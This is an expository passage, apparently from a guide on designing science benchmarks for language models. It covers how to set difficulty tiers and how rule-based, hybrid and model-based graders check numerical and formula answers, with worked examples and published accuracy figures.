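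Models evidently don't follow the reference program line by line. Ding and colleagues estimate that each line would take at least ten tokens to work through, so a typical Level 3 problem would need more than a million tokens, more than these models could write. GPT-5's correct answers at Level 3 must come mostly from shorter methods or guesses. For example, one task asks for all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. If there are none, a model can try a few combinations, give up and still answer correctly. The researchers removed any problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five Level 3 samples, but this would not remove problems with shortcuts that work only some of the time.

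The median input also grew from 66 tokens at Level 1 to 2,702 at Level 3, and accuracy dropped sharply once inputs exceeded about 100 tokens. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the amount of information the model had to track rather than the number of steps.

Response length is a less reliable measure than the number of steps. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes of one type. For each maze, the model learned to write out the search performed by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and then the path. The number of operations A* needs exactly measures each maze's difficulty.

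On new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its written search roughly followed the true difficulty. On some other types of maze, this relationship disappeared. The clearest failure was on grids with no walls, the easiest problems. The model solved only five out of 100, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's working depends on how much a problem resembles its training data, not on how much computation the problem needs.

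That conclusion is too strong for large language models, because this model had only about 380 million parameters and had learned only mazes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) studied much larger models and found that they wrote more on harder problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Still, the maze experiment suggests that a model may write a long answer to an individual simple problem because the problem is unfamiliar, and a tier based on the length of that answer would be too high.

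Length is only one kind of difficulty. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) has models carry out experiments in simulated physical scenes. It labels a scene "hard" if a reference solution takes more than three interventions and later actions depend on earlier observations. In one such scene, the model must tilt a slope repeatedly to find the angle at which an object starts to slide. A separate label records whether a scene involves one physical concept or several.

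Most of the seven models scored below 30% on the most difficult single-concept scenes, so a long procedure alone was enough to make a scene hard for them. But in scenes with several concepts, long procedures were not consistently harder than short ones. Each category has at most 15 scenes, too few for a reliable comparison, but keeping the two labels separate makes such patterns visible.

### Measuring difficulty from results

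A designer can measure difficulty by how often solvers fail instead of inferring it from the length of the solution. For PhysUniBench, Wang and colleagues used the success rate of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, over 16 attempts at each question. The same attempts determined which questions became multiple-choice. They removed the questions the model always solved, ranked the remaining open-ended ones by success rate and divided them into five levels of about equal size. They assigned levels to the multiple-choice questions in the same way, using another 16 attempts.

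| Model | Open-ended, Level 1 | Open-ended, Level 5 | Multiple-choice, Level 1 | Multiple-choice, Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.8% | 22.7% | 60.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 42.3% | 72.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 40.4% | 71.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.2% | 32.5% | 25.7% | 28.9% |

On the open-ended questions, all ten models scored lower at each successive level, so questions that are hard for Qwen are generally hard for other models too. The multiple-choice levels apply much less well across models. Qwen lost 50 points between the first and last levels, GPT-5 lost 13, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better at Level 5 than at Level 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on particular models may have introduced bias. Sixteen attempts per item also give only a rough estimate of its success rate. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is 12.5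 points, so many items could have landed in a neighbouring level by chance.

Using many models reduces both problems. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the solvers together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model j solves item i is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of solving the item if the two are equal, 88% if its ability is two units higher than the difficulty, and 12% if it is two units lower. Fitting the formula to all the results puts items and models on one scale.

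Gjølbye and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 32 models on 500 problems in each of three domains, then compared the estimated difficulties with existing labels. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Problems | Existing label | Rank correlation with measured difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | Codeforces rating | 0.55 |
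| Competition mathematics | Level from 1 to 5 | 0.42 |
| Logic puzzles | Number of conditions to satisfy | 0.56 |

The number of conditions in a logic puzzle is the closest of these labels to a step count. The correlation was only moderate, even though the puzzles ranged widely, from 4 to 45 conditions. Counting a problem's parts is a useful guide to its difficulty for models, but much of the variation in difficulty has other causes.

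Item response theory needs results from many models, ideally of very different abilities, but a new benchmark may have results from only a few. The Rasch model can't give a finite difficulty to an item that no model solves. The difficulty estimates are also specific to the models of a certain period, so the ranking of items can change when newer models have different strengths.

Human solving time doesn't depend on any model, and it is easy to understand. If a problem takes a student 20 minutes, readers know roughly what a model has achieved by solving it. But proper measurements are expensive, since several people have to work on each problem, and they must know the subject well enough that gaps in their education don't add to the time.

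People and models also find different tasks hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, although a typical one would take an expert up to a day. A student can read a value off a phase diagram in moments, but many models in 2025 had trouble doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 77% of MatSciBench's text-only items but only 39% of those with images. That gap is far larger than the 13 points between its scores on easy and hard text-only items.

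### Setting and checking the tiers

A designer should first decide whether the tiers will describe the problems or the performance of current models. A step count describes the problem and remains valid as models improve. A failure rate is a better guide to which items will separate models today, but it goes out of date. Both are worth publishing, in separate columns.

A written definition of a step matters more for the count than the choice of software. A step could be applying a law, reading a value from a figure or eliminating an unknown, but not routine rearrangement or substitution. By this definition, the ice crystal problem has one step, and the band gap problem has two because the solver has to apply the conductivity formula and eliminate the constant. The count should use the shortest correct solution an expert can find, because textbooks vary in how much algebra they print. Two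 people should independently count the steps in about 100 solutions and revise the definition until they mostly agree. If a language model then labels the rest, they should check its counts against their own on new items.

The designer should publish the number of steps in each solution so that testers can choose their own cut-offs. These counts also determine how many tiers make sense. If half the items have a single step, as in MatSciBench, "one step" and "several steps" may be the only meaningful division.

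The designer can measure difficulty from results by running models of varied ability from several developers, with several attempts per item. With a few dozen models, a Rasch model is worth fitting. With fewer, the average failure rate is simpler and probably just as good. The published label should include the date and the names of the models. These models' scores by tier are not a fair test of the tiers, because the tiers are partly based on their mistakes.

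The main check is whether accuracy falls from easier to harder tiers for models that weren't used to set the tiers. It should also fall within each field; otherwise the tiers may only be separating easy fields from hard ones. Each tier also needs enough items to detect the drop. MatSciBench's 508 easy and 213 hard text-only items are just enough to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points for a model with about 75% accuracy.

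The items on which the two labels disagree are worth reading one by one. If nearly every strong model fails a one-step problem, the problem may depend on an obscure fact, or its reference answer may be wrong. A ten-step problem that even weak models solve may have a shortcut, or it may have been in their training data.

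## Grading answers by rule

A *rule-based grader* is a program that compares a model's answer with the reference answer by fixed rules. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same response the same mark every time. Many of its mistakes happen before the comparison, when it finds the answer in the response and interprets the notation.

MatSciBench grades its numerical answers by rule. Zhang and colleagues adapted a grader released with Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, and set the tolerance to 5%. A language model makes the final decision on formulas.

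### Finding and cleaning the answer

A response to the spring problem can run to a page and contain a dozen numbers, so testers usually ask the model to put its final answer in a box. The command for this is `\boxed{}` from LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use to write mathematics. MatSciBench's prompt specifies a single box containing only the answer, without its unit.

To extract the contents of a box, a program has to count braces until they balance. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, which means ½, the first closing brace belongs to the numerator, so a program that stopped there would extract `\frac{1`. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper about training models on mathematics, describes a typical procedure. The program takes the last box in the response or, if there is none, looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is". It doesn't fall back on the last number in the response,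 because that number could match the reference answer by coincidence. Using the last number could also cause a correct response to be marked wrong, for instance if a response to the spring problem ended by remarking that 207 GPa is a normal stiffness for steel.

The program then rewrites both answers in a standard notation, so that 926, 926.0 and 9.26 × 10² count as the same number. Some notation is ambiguous. In the band gap problem, "1,100" is a single conductivity, but a program could read it as a pair of answers, 1 and 100. The procedure in *Entropy Regularization* applies two sets of cleaning rules and accepts a match under either. This rejects fewer correct answers but can also accept more wrong ones. The cleaning also deletes units, which rarely matters in pure mathematics but can change the meaning of a scientific answer.

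### Answers in another unit

MatSciBench stores the unit of each reference answer in a separate field, but the model's box contains only a number. Suppose a model solves the spring problem correctly, expresses the strength in gigapascals and boxes 0.926. The grader compares 0.926 with 926 and rejects it, since it can't convert the answer without knowing which unit the model used. Conversely, a model that wrongly concludes that the strength is 926 kPa, a thousandth of the true value, will box 926 and be marked correct.

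A model could box a correct answer to the ice crystal problem and still lose the mark, because the question doesn't name a unit for the critical radius. The printed solution gives the result as both 1.10 × 10⁻⁹ m and 1.10 nm, but only one of these numbers can match the reference. The kaolinite problem avoids this risk by asking for both amounts in mol%. Testers can estimate how often this happens by counting the rejected answers that differ from the reference by exactly a power of ten or another common conversion factor.

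If the box includes the unit, the program can convert both answers to the same unit before it compares them. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, give the example of an answer of 600 nm and a reference of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. They added conversion rules to an existing mathematics checker to handle such cases.

Most conversions only multiply by a constant, but converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin means adding 273.15, while a temperature *difference* is the same number in both units. Other conversions require information about the material. The fired clay in the kaolinite problem is 44.5% silica by moles but about 36% by weight, and a general table of units isn't enough to convert between the two figures.

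### Comparing numbers and lists

Once both answers are numbers in the same unit, the grader accepts the model's answer a if it is close enough to the reference r:

|a − r| ≤ max(τ|r|, δ)

Here τ is the relative tolerance, such as 0.05, and δ is a tiny absolute tolerance for reference answers at or near zero. The total entropy change in the nitrogen question discussed earlier is exactly zero, so a relative tolerance of 5% allows no error. Without δ, the grader would reject an answer of 10⁻¹⁶ J/K, though rounding in computer arithmetic often produces such tiny values in place of zero.

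Lists need a few more rules, which this pseudocode includes:

```
function grade(answer, reference, tau, delta):
    if answer cannot be read:
        return UNREADABLE
    if reference is a list:
        if answer is not a list of the same length:
            return WRONG
        for each pair (a, r) in order:
            if grade(a, r, tau, delta) is not CORRECT:
                return WRONG
        return CORRECT
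    if |answer − reference| ≤ max(tau × |reference|, delta):
        return CORRECT
    return WRONG
```

With a 5% tolerance, these rules accept an answer to the kaolinite problem if the first number is between 42.3 and 46.7 and the second is between 52.7 and 58.3. A model that lists the mullite first will fail, so the question has to specify the order. For answers with no natural order, such as the solutions of a quadratic equation, the program should try every pairing of the model's answers with the correct ones.

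Requiring every entry to be right also makes long lists hard, because each entry adds another chance of a mistake, as each step does in a long solution.

Zhang and colleagues chose a 5% tolerance to allow for approximation in calculations and in reading values from images. Text-only problems rarely need that much. In the band gap problem, converting the temperatures with 273.15 instead of 273 and using a more precise value of Boltzmann's constant changes the answer by less than 0.1%. A tolerance of 1% would easily cover ordinary rounding, and designers could reserve 5% for problems that require reading a graph.

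A percentage is also a poor measure of error for some quantities:

- **Temperatures:** An answer of 30 °C is 50% too high if the reference is 20 °C. In kelvin, the same answer is 303 against 293, which is only 3.4% too high and would pass.
- **Logarithmic scales:** At pH 7, a 5% tolerance allows an error of 0.35, which means the concentration of hydrogen ions can be wrong by a factor of more than two.
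- **Counts:** A 5% tolerance accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 20 or more.

The problem with counts affects much stricter graders too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors, describes a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, as a relative tolerance of 0.01% would. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which tested several mathematics checkers, reports that overall they accepted the answer in 16% of 1,287 off-by-one tests.

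### A wrong method within the tolerance

One of MatSciBench's hard problems shows how a tolerance can hide a mistake in the physics. Ceramic parts break at different stresses because they contain different flaws. The Weibull distribution gives the probability F that a part will break at stress σ:

F = 1 − exp[−(σ/σ₀)ᵐ]

In this problem, m is 9 and 40% of parts break at 250 MPa. The task is to find the stress at which only 10% break.

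Rearranging the formula gives (σ/σ₀)ᵐ = ln[1/(1 − F)]. Dividing this equation for F = 0.1 by the same equation for F = 0.4 eliminates σ₀:

σ = 250 × [ln(1/0.9) / ln(1/0.6)]^(1/9) = 250 × (0.1054/0.5108)^(1/9) = 209.8 MPa

A solver might instead drop the exponential and treat F as equal to (σ/σ₀)ᵐ, which is a good approximation only when F is small. That gives

σ = 250 × (0.1/0.4)^(1/9) = 214.3 MPa

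The result is about 2% too high. It passes with a 5% tolerance, which accepts 199.3 to 220.3 MPa, but fails with a 1% tolerance, which accepts only 207.7 to 211.9 MPa.

The ninth root greatly reduces the effect of errors in the ratio inside the brackets. The correct ratio is 0.206, but a solver could use anything from 0.130 to 0.320 and still be within 5% of the right answer. Problems with an exponent greater than one have the opposite difficulty, because the exponent magnifies small rounding errors.

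Tightening the tolerance can fix this, but choosing better numbers is often simpler. If 90% of parts broke at 250 MPa, the correct answer would be 177.5 MPa and the shortcut would give 195.8 MPa. These differ by about 10%, so even a 5% tolerance would separate them.

For an existing benchmark, testers can grade the same responses at tolerances of both 1% and 5% without new model runs. The few answers that pass only at 5% are worth reading, because they will include both harmless rounding and mistakes like this one.

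### Testing whether two formulas are equal

Formulas are harder to compare because the same expression can take many forms. The usual tool is SymPy, a free *computer algebra system* (a program that manipulates formulas symbolically). The grader translates both answers from LaTeX into SymPy's notation, subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Some expressions take extremely long to simplify, so the grader also needs a time limit. *Entropy Regularization* uses five seconds.

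Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, used this method for 500 physics problems whose answers are formulas. One asks for the tension in a rope tied around three touching balls with a fourth resting on top, where each ball has weight P. The reference answer is √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and PHYBench's grader gave it zero, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found in an audit. The two answers are identical:

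P/(3√6) = P√6/(3 × 6) = √6P/18 ≈ 0.136P

SymPy can handle this identity, so the failure probably occurred when the program was extracting or translating the answer. PHYBench gives a score of zero if any step causes an error. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong formula from one that the program couldn't read.

Other correct answers fail because of similarly small differences. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a SymPy-based checker that rejected −4in because the reference had the n before the i and printed the i in upright type. The checker also rejected a formula that used a different letter for the summation index, which does not change the sum.

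Scientific formulas often mix symbols with rounded numbers, which also makes them hard to grade by rule. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the reference answer is 10⁶(−1000α)/(2 ln 3ω) and the model's is −4.557 × 10⁸α/ω. If "ln 3ω" means ω times the logarithm of 3, the exact coefficient is −4.551 × 10⁸, so the model's formula is right apart from a rounding error of about 0.1%, but an exact algebraic test will reject it. A program could also read "ln 3ω" as the logarithm of 3ω, which would make the two formulas entirely different.

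Graders can avoid some of these problems by substituting numbers for the symbols. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which uses SymPy to catch mistakes while a model is still writing, evaluates both sides of an equation at sampled values and checks whether the results agree within a tolerance. For the rope problem, setting P to 1 gives 0.136 on both sides. Agreement at several well-spread points is strong evidence that the two sides are equal, though not proof. If all the points had very small failure probabilities, the Weibull shortcut would pass the test as a correct formula.

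A grader's assumptions about symbols can also make it accept wrong answers. PHYBench's grader treats every symbol as positive to speed up simplification. This is reasonable for a mass or a length, but for a coordinate x, the grader would simplify √(x²) to x and accept an answer that has the wrong sign when x is negative.

### Partial credit for formulas

A pass-or-fail grader gives the same zero to a formula with one wrong coefficient and to complete nonsense. Qiu and colleagues introduced the *Expression Edit Distance* (EED) score to distinguish them. The program represents each formula as a tree in which every number, variable, function and operation is a *node*. The tree for 2L sin ωt looks like this:

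```
×
├── 2
├── L
└── sin
    └── ×
        ├── ω
        └── t
```

The program finds the smallest number of edits that turn the reference tree into the model's tree, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one node. The relative distance r is this number divided by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The score is 100 if r is 0, 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6, and 0 if r is larger.

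Suppose the reference answer is 2L sin ωt and the model answers 2L sin 2ωt. The reference tree has seven nodes, and inserting a 2 beside ω and t takes one edit. So r is 1/7, and the score is 60 − 14.3 = 45.7. The score depends partly on how the program builds the tree. If each multiplication could join only two factors, the reference tree would have eight nodes and the change would take two edits, so the score would be 35.

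The program counts fewer edits when an answer omits or adds a whole term, because the rest of the formula may be right. Omitting or adding a branch with x nodes, where x is more than 5, counts as 5 + 0.6(x − 5) edits. Leaving out a 12-node term therefore counts as 9.2 edits instead of 12.

A high score means that two formulas look alike, which is only loosely related to how serious the mistake is. If L is a length, these answers to the same problem all get 45.7:

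| Answer | Mistake |
|---|---|
| 2L sin 2ωt | The oscillation is twice as fast |
| L sin ωt | The oscillation is half as large |
| 2L cos ωt | The oscillation starts at its maximum instead of zero |
| 2t sin ωt | The result is a time instead of a length |

A simple check of dimensions would show that the last answer can't be right. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the score weights all nodes equally and suggest adding such a check. The same mistake also lowers the score less in a longer formula, since r depends on the size of the reference tree. The score is based only on the final formula, so it doesn't measure how much of the derivation was correct.

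An average EED score is difficult to interpret without the accuracy. In the original 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 36.9% and an average EED score of 49.5. Its correct answers contributed 36.9 points to that average, so its wrong answers must have averaged about 20 points each.

Qiu and colleagues also say that the EED score improves "sample efficiency" by 204%, so that 500 problems are as informative as about 1,500 with pass-or-fail marking. They calculated this by comparing each score's standard error with the score itself. But partial credit raises every model's score, which shrinks the error relative to the score even if the models are no easier to tell apart, just as adding 50 points to every model's score would.

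A better test is to divide the gap between two models by its standard error. The next table lists this ratio for the published scores. The last column shows how many pass-or-fail problems it would take to match 500 problems with EED scores.

| Models compared | Gap in standard errors, EED | Gap in standard errors, accuracy | Equivalent number of pass-or-fail problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | about 610 |
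| o3 and o4-mini, both at high effort | 1.8 | 2.0 | about 420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 5.0 | 3.8 | about 850 |

Partial credit helped most with the two weaker models, which got few answers completely right, but it made o3 and o4-mini slightly harder to tell apart. It improved some comparisons, though by much less than tripling the benchmark's size would.

### Extending the score to other kinds of answer

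*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 520 problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Its *Scalable Expression Edit Distance* (SEED) uses the same scoring formula but handles more types of answer. It compares tuples entry by entry and averages the scores, checks whether the ends of an interval are open or closed, and converts units in numerical answers.

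For equations, SEED moves all terms to one side and compares the resulting expressions. In the published example, the reference equation has 13 nodes and the model's version contains one extra term with a single node, so the score is 60 − 100 × 1/13, or about 52. Equivalent equations can still differ after this step. The equations x² + y² = 1 and 2x² + 2y² = 2 describe the same circle, but one resulting expression is twice the other, so a grader needs an extra rule to recognise that they are equivalent.

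Wang and colleagues compared several graders with experts who had marked answers as right or wrong. SEED's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' marks, compared with only 0.41 for the rule-based grader from an older benchmark, OlympiadBench. The researchers attribute this result partly to partial credit, but they counted an answer as correct only if its SEED score was 100, which removed partial credit from the comparison. The result is good evidence that careful cleaning and support for more answer types make a rule-based grader more accurate. It doesn't show whether partial scores, such as 52, are meaningful to a physicist.

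### Asking for a number instead of a formula

The simplest way to avoid comparing formulas is to ask for a number. Chandra and colleagues did this for TheoPhysEval, their set of 50 unpublished physics problems. They were concerned that agents would use different symbols for the same quantity, and that a language model translating between notations would introduce errors.

One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into photons by scattering off electrons in a solid. The researchers added a description of how the solid responds to electric fields, and values for the strength of the interaction, the plasma frequency (16.6 eV), the refractive index and the axion's speed. They asked for the rate in eV at two axion masses, 25 eV and 15 eV, in that order, so the grader only has to check two numbers.

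The researchers supplied values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, because a list of only the relevant values would have shown the agents which quantities belonged in the formula. Asking for two masses also makes a lucky match less likely. One mass lies on each side of the plasma frequency, so a solver who overlooks a change in behaviour there would presumably get one of them wrong.

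This approach has drawbacks. The original question covered both fast and slow axions, but the numerical version tests only the slow ones. At the given speed, a thousandth of the speed of light, relativistic corrections are typically around one part in a million, so an answer that wrongly omitted them would pass. A model with the right formula can also lose the mark through an arithmetic slip, which is a greater risk for models that can't run code. Problems with numerical answers must still state their conventions, as the two underspecified problems in TheoPhysEval showed. One other problem in the set was hard to convert to numerical form.

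For most benchmarks, asking for a formula's values at two or three well-chosen points is probably worth these drawbacks. The values are nearly as hard to get right by accident as the formula itself, and the grader is much less likely to reject a correct answer.

### How often rule-based graders are wrong

Researchers usually describe a grader's errors by its *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of correct answers that it accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three widely used mathematics graders, including Qwen's, using responses from a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. All three had a precision above 99%, but recall fell as low as 78% on Skywork-OR1, a difficult set of problems.

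If a grader accepts almost no wrong answers, a model's measured score is roughly its true accuracy multiplied by the grader's recall. At 78% recall, a model that solves 90% of the problems will score about 70%, and one that solves 50% will score about 39%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 31. Huang and colleagues also found that recall tends to be worse on complex problems that only strong models can solve, which would shrink the gap further.

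More recent work confirms that rejecting correct answers is the main weakness. *Checking the Checkers* reports these results from several studies:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Average recall of 86–93%, with precision of at least 99% |
| General science questions | Average recall of 35–58% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 10.4% false negatives and no false positives |
| 226,000 rejected responses | 38.5% were correct |

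Recall is lower in general science than in mathematics, so designers who borrow a mathematics grader risk marking more correct answers wrong. The drop is probably smaller for MatSciBench than for general science, because 92% of its answers are numbers.

Zheng and colleagues tested their rule-based checker on about 2,000 physics answers with verified labels. It finished in under two minutes but judged only 38.6% of them correctly. GPT-4o had rewritten correct answers in many equivalent forms to make the test difficult, so this result doesn't estimate the checker's error rate on ordinary responses.

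*Where the Verifier Fails* shows that each checker wrongly rejects different kinds of correct answers. The researchers certified alternative versions of correct answers as equivalent and gave them to several checkers, whose overall acceptance rates differed by up to 41 percentage points. One checker, mv-latex, accepted every unreduced fraction and nearly every rewritten square root, but rejected 37% of answers with changes to white space. Another, strip-string, rejected 35% of the rewritten square roots.

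A third checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of the answers and was right every time. It couldn't read the rest. Improving its translation step can fix that, whereas a checker that misjudges answers it has read correctly needs a better equivalence test. This is why the pseudocode above returns UNREADABLE separately from WRONG. A designer can send the unreadable answers to a person or a language model and leave the rest to the rules.

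Running a model several times doesn't average these errors away. If the grader handles the form of a reference answer badly, it may reject the correct answer on every attempt. In one study, *Checking the Checkers* found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on eight responses to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may account for part of this.

Unexpected scores are a good reason to read the rejected answers. On MatSciBench's text-only items, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4%, 13 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weaker reasoning could explain this, but so could unboxed answers or answers in unexpected units. Reading a few dozen of the rejected responses would probably show the cause.

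### Writing questions that a program can grade

Many of these failures are easier to prevent in the question than to repair in the grader:

1. **Name the quantity, unit and form of the answer.** The spring problem could end with "Give the yield strength in MPa." Asking the model to include the unit in the box as well lets the grader catch conversions and unit mistakes.
2. **State the order of multiple answers,** as the kaolinite problem does. If the parts are independent, consider making them separate items.
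3. **Ask for a number where possible.** Supply values for irrelevant quantities too if the choice of variables is part of the test.
4. **Choose values that expose likely mistakes.** Work out the results of two or three plausible wrong methods, and change the numbers if any of these results falls within the tolerance.
5. **Set the tolerance for each item.** About 1% suits most text-only calculations, 5% suits values read from a graph, and counts should match exactly.
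6. **For formulas, list the symbols that the answer may contain.** Define each one, including its sign, and check that the reference answer uses no others. Qiu and colleagues found an OlympiadBench problem about a floating soap bubble whose reference answer included the surface tension γ, although γ was not among the symbols the question told solvers to use.
7. **Ask for a single expression instead of an equation.** "Find T" has fewer equivalent answers than "Find the relation between T and v". PHYBench applies this rule to all its problems.

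The designer should test the grader before running any models. For each type of answer, the designer can write about ten correct versions in different notation and several wrong ones, including one with the wrong unit, one with the sign reversed and one that results from a common shortcut. If the grader rejects a correct version, the cleaning rules have a gap. If it accepts a wrong one, usually either the tolerance is too wide or the question needs different numbers.

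## Grading answers with a language model

A rule-based grader rejects some correct answers because it can't read the notation, doesn't support the unit or fails to recognise that two formulas are equal. A language model can grade many of these answers correctly. For example, it can recognise that 0.926 GPa and 926 MPa are the same strength when given the whole response to the spring problem and the reference answer. But it costs more to run than a program, and it sometimes accepts answers that are plainly wrong. Many designers therefore build a *hybrid grader*, in which rules grade the answers they can handle and a language model grades the rest.

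### Which answers go to the model

MatSciBench grades numerical answers by rule, but Gemini 2.0 Flash makes the final decision on the 104 items whose answer is a formula. The paper's introduction describes the grading as "rule-based judgment", which is true only of the numerical items. Those items get no second check, so a correct answer in a different unit is marked wrong.

Zheng and colleagues instead send the model every answer that the rules reject. Their PHYSICS dataset contains 8,284 textbook problems, each in English and Chinese. A program with unit conversion rules checks each answer first. If it rejects the answer, a language model checks again for equivalent units and simplifications that the program missed. The answer counts as wrong only if both reject it.

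Suppose the rules accept a share r of the correct answers, and the model accepts a share m of the correct answers that the rules reject. The hybrid then accepts

r + (1 − r)m

of all correct answers. If r is 80% and m is 90%, that comes to 98%. The same formula applies to wrong answers, though. If the rules accept 1% of those and the model accepts 5% of the rest, the hybrid accepts about 6%. The design works because rule-based graders accept so few wrong answers to begin with, which leaves the model's leniency as the main risk.

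The second check made a very large difference to scores on the 2,000 test questions in PHYSICS:

| Model | Rules only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 55.3% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 25.1% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 45.1% |
| o3 (high effort) | 23.3% | 58.9% |

Among all the models tested, o3 ranked fourth when graded by rules alone and first when graded by the hybrid. Of the answers the hybrid accepted, the rules accepted about half of R1's but only 40% of o3's, presumably because o3 wrote more of its answers in forms the program couldn't match. A grader that rejects correct answers can therefore change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

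### What the instructions say

MatSciBench prompts Gemini to act as an expert judge, decide whether an answer matches the reference, and put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not solve the problem". This is sensible, because Gemini 2.0 Flash solved only 59.9% of the text-only items itself, so it would often reject correct answers if it compared them with its own solutions. It still has to do some algebra to recognise that P/(3√6) equals √6P/18, and the prompt allows this.

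The rest of the prompt is less suited to formulas. It tells the judge to focus on "the numerical values and key concepts" and to tolerate small numerical differences, but it doesn't define "small". One wrong sign or exponent can make a formula wrong, and neither is obviously a key concept.

Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's decisions with a person's. Errors by the judge would have a limited effect on the overall score, since formulas make up under 8% of the items. If the judge got a tenth of them wrong, all in the same direction, the score would move by about 0.8 points. One person could mark all the formula answers from the 11 models in the main comparison, at most 1,144, in about 19 hours at a minute each.

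### Models trained to grade

Some researchers train a model to grade answers, usually a small one that takes little compute to run. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 of these *verifiers*, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. An xVerify model receives a question, a full response and a reference answer. It must find the final answer among the intermediate results and classify it as equivalent to the reference or not.

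The training data came from 15 language models answering questions from 17 existing datasets. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, and people checked the harder mathematics questions and the cases where the two labels differed. The researchers then added variations, such as equivalent formulas and different ways of stating an answer, for a total of 43,204 training examples. People checked every label in the test data. On questions from datasets not used in training, the xVerify models in the main comparison were right 95.5% to 96.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o at 96.2%.

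Scientific answers proved much harder to grade. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,500 responses, divided equally among five subjects. Artificial rewrites, such as a formula in another form, make up 30% of the test. The researchers selected responses on which five language models disagreed, and kept only those on which human experts agreed. Right and wrong responses are balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

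| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

In physics, xVerify got little more than half of its verdicts right. Even GPT-5 got fewer than half right on rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. The researchers chose difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate error rates on ordinary responses. They also favored responses on which the experts disagreed with the models, which would make any expert mistakes more common in the sample.

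SCI-Verifier was trained on 14,000 examples produced by the same process as the test, which gave it an advantage on that test. Two test sets built by other teams provide better evidence that a small verifier can match a large general model. SCI-Verifier scored 93.0% and 90.3% on them, compared with 91.8% and 90.4% for GPT-5.

xVerify outputs only a verdict, while SCI-Verifier reasons first, writing out a short comparison and using about 490 tokens per answer. SCI-Verifier's accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers trained it to skip this step. But when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason first, its accuracy rose by only half a point on one test set and fell slightly on the other. Reasoning probably matters most when it takes some work to tell whether two answers are equivalent, as it often does with formulas and units.

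A grader's accuracy on one test is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. On the graded answers that Zheng and colleagues assembled for PHYSICS, applying rules first and then GPT-4o gave an accuracy of only 58.6%. Replacing GPT-4o with xVerify-8B raised this to 83.3%, and further training xVerify-8B on just 918 examples raised it to 95.9%. The last figure probably overstates the grader's accuracy, because GPT-4o generated both the training and the test answers from similar instructions.

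Those instructions also include an example with the kind of mistake the grader is supposed to catch. The reference pressure is 10⁶/(2 ln 3), or about 455,120 Pa, but the list of equivalent answers includes "455.1" with no unit, which is correct only in kilopascals. People reviewed the generated answers afterwards, but designers who train a verifier should also check the examples in their prompts.

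### Marking by rubric

Some questions have many valid answers that no single reference can represent. A rubric handles these by giving marks for each thing that any good answer must contain. MatSciBench marks only the two amounts in the kaolinite problem, but a rubric could also cover the phases and their compositions:

| Criterion | Marks |
|---|---|
| Names silica and mullite as the phases | 1 |
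| Gives their alumina contents as 0 and 60 mol% | 1 |
| Gives the amounts as 44.5 and 55.5 mol%, or the equivalent by weight with the unit stated | 1 |

The answer could then be a table, a paragraph or a labelled sketch described in words, and the question would no longer have to name the phases.

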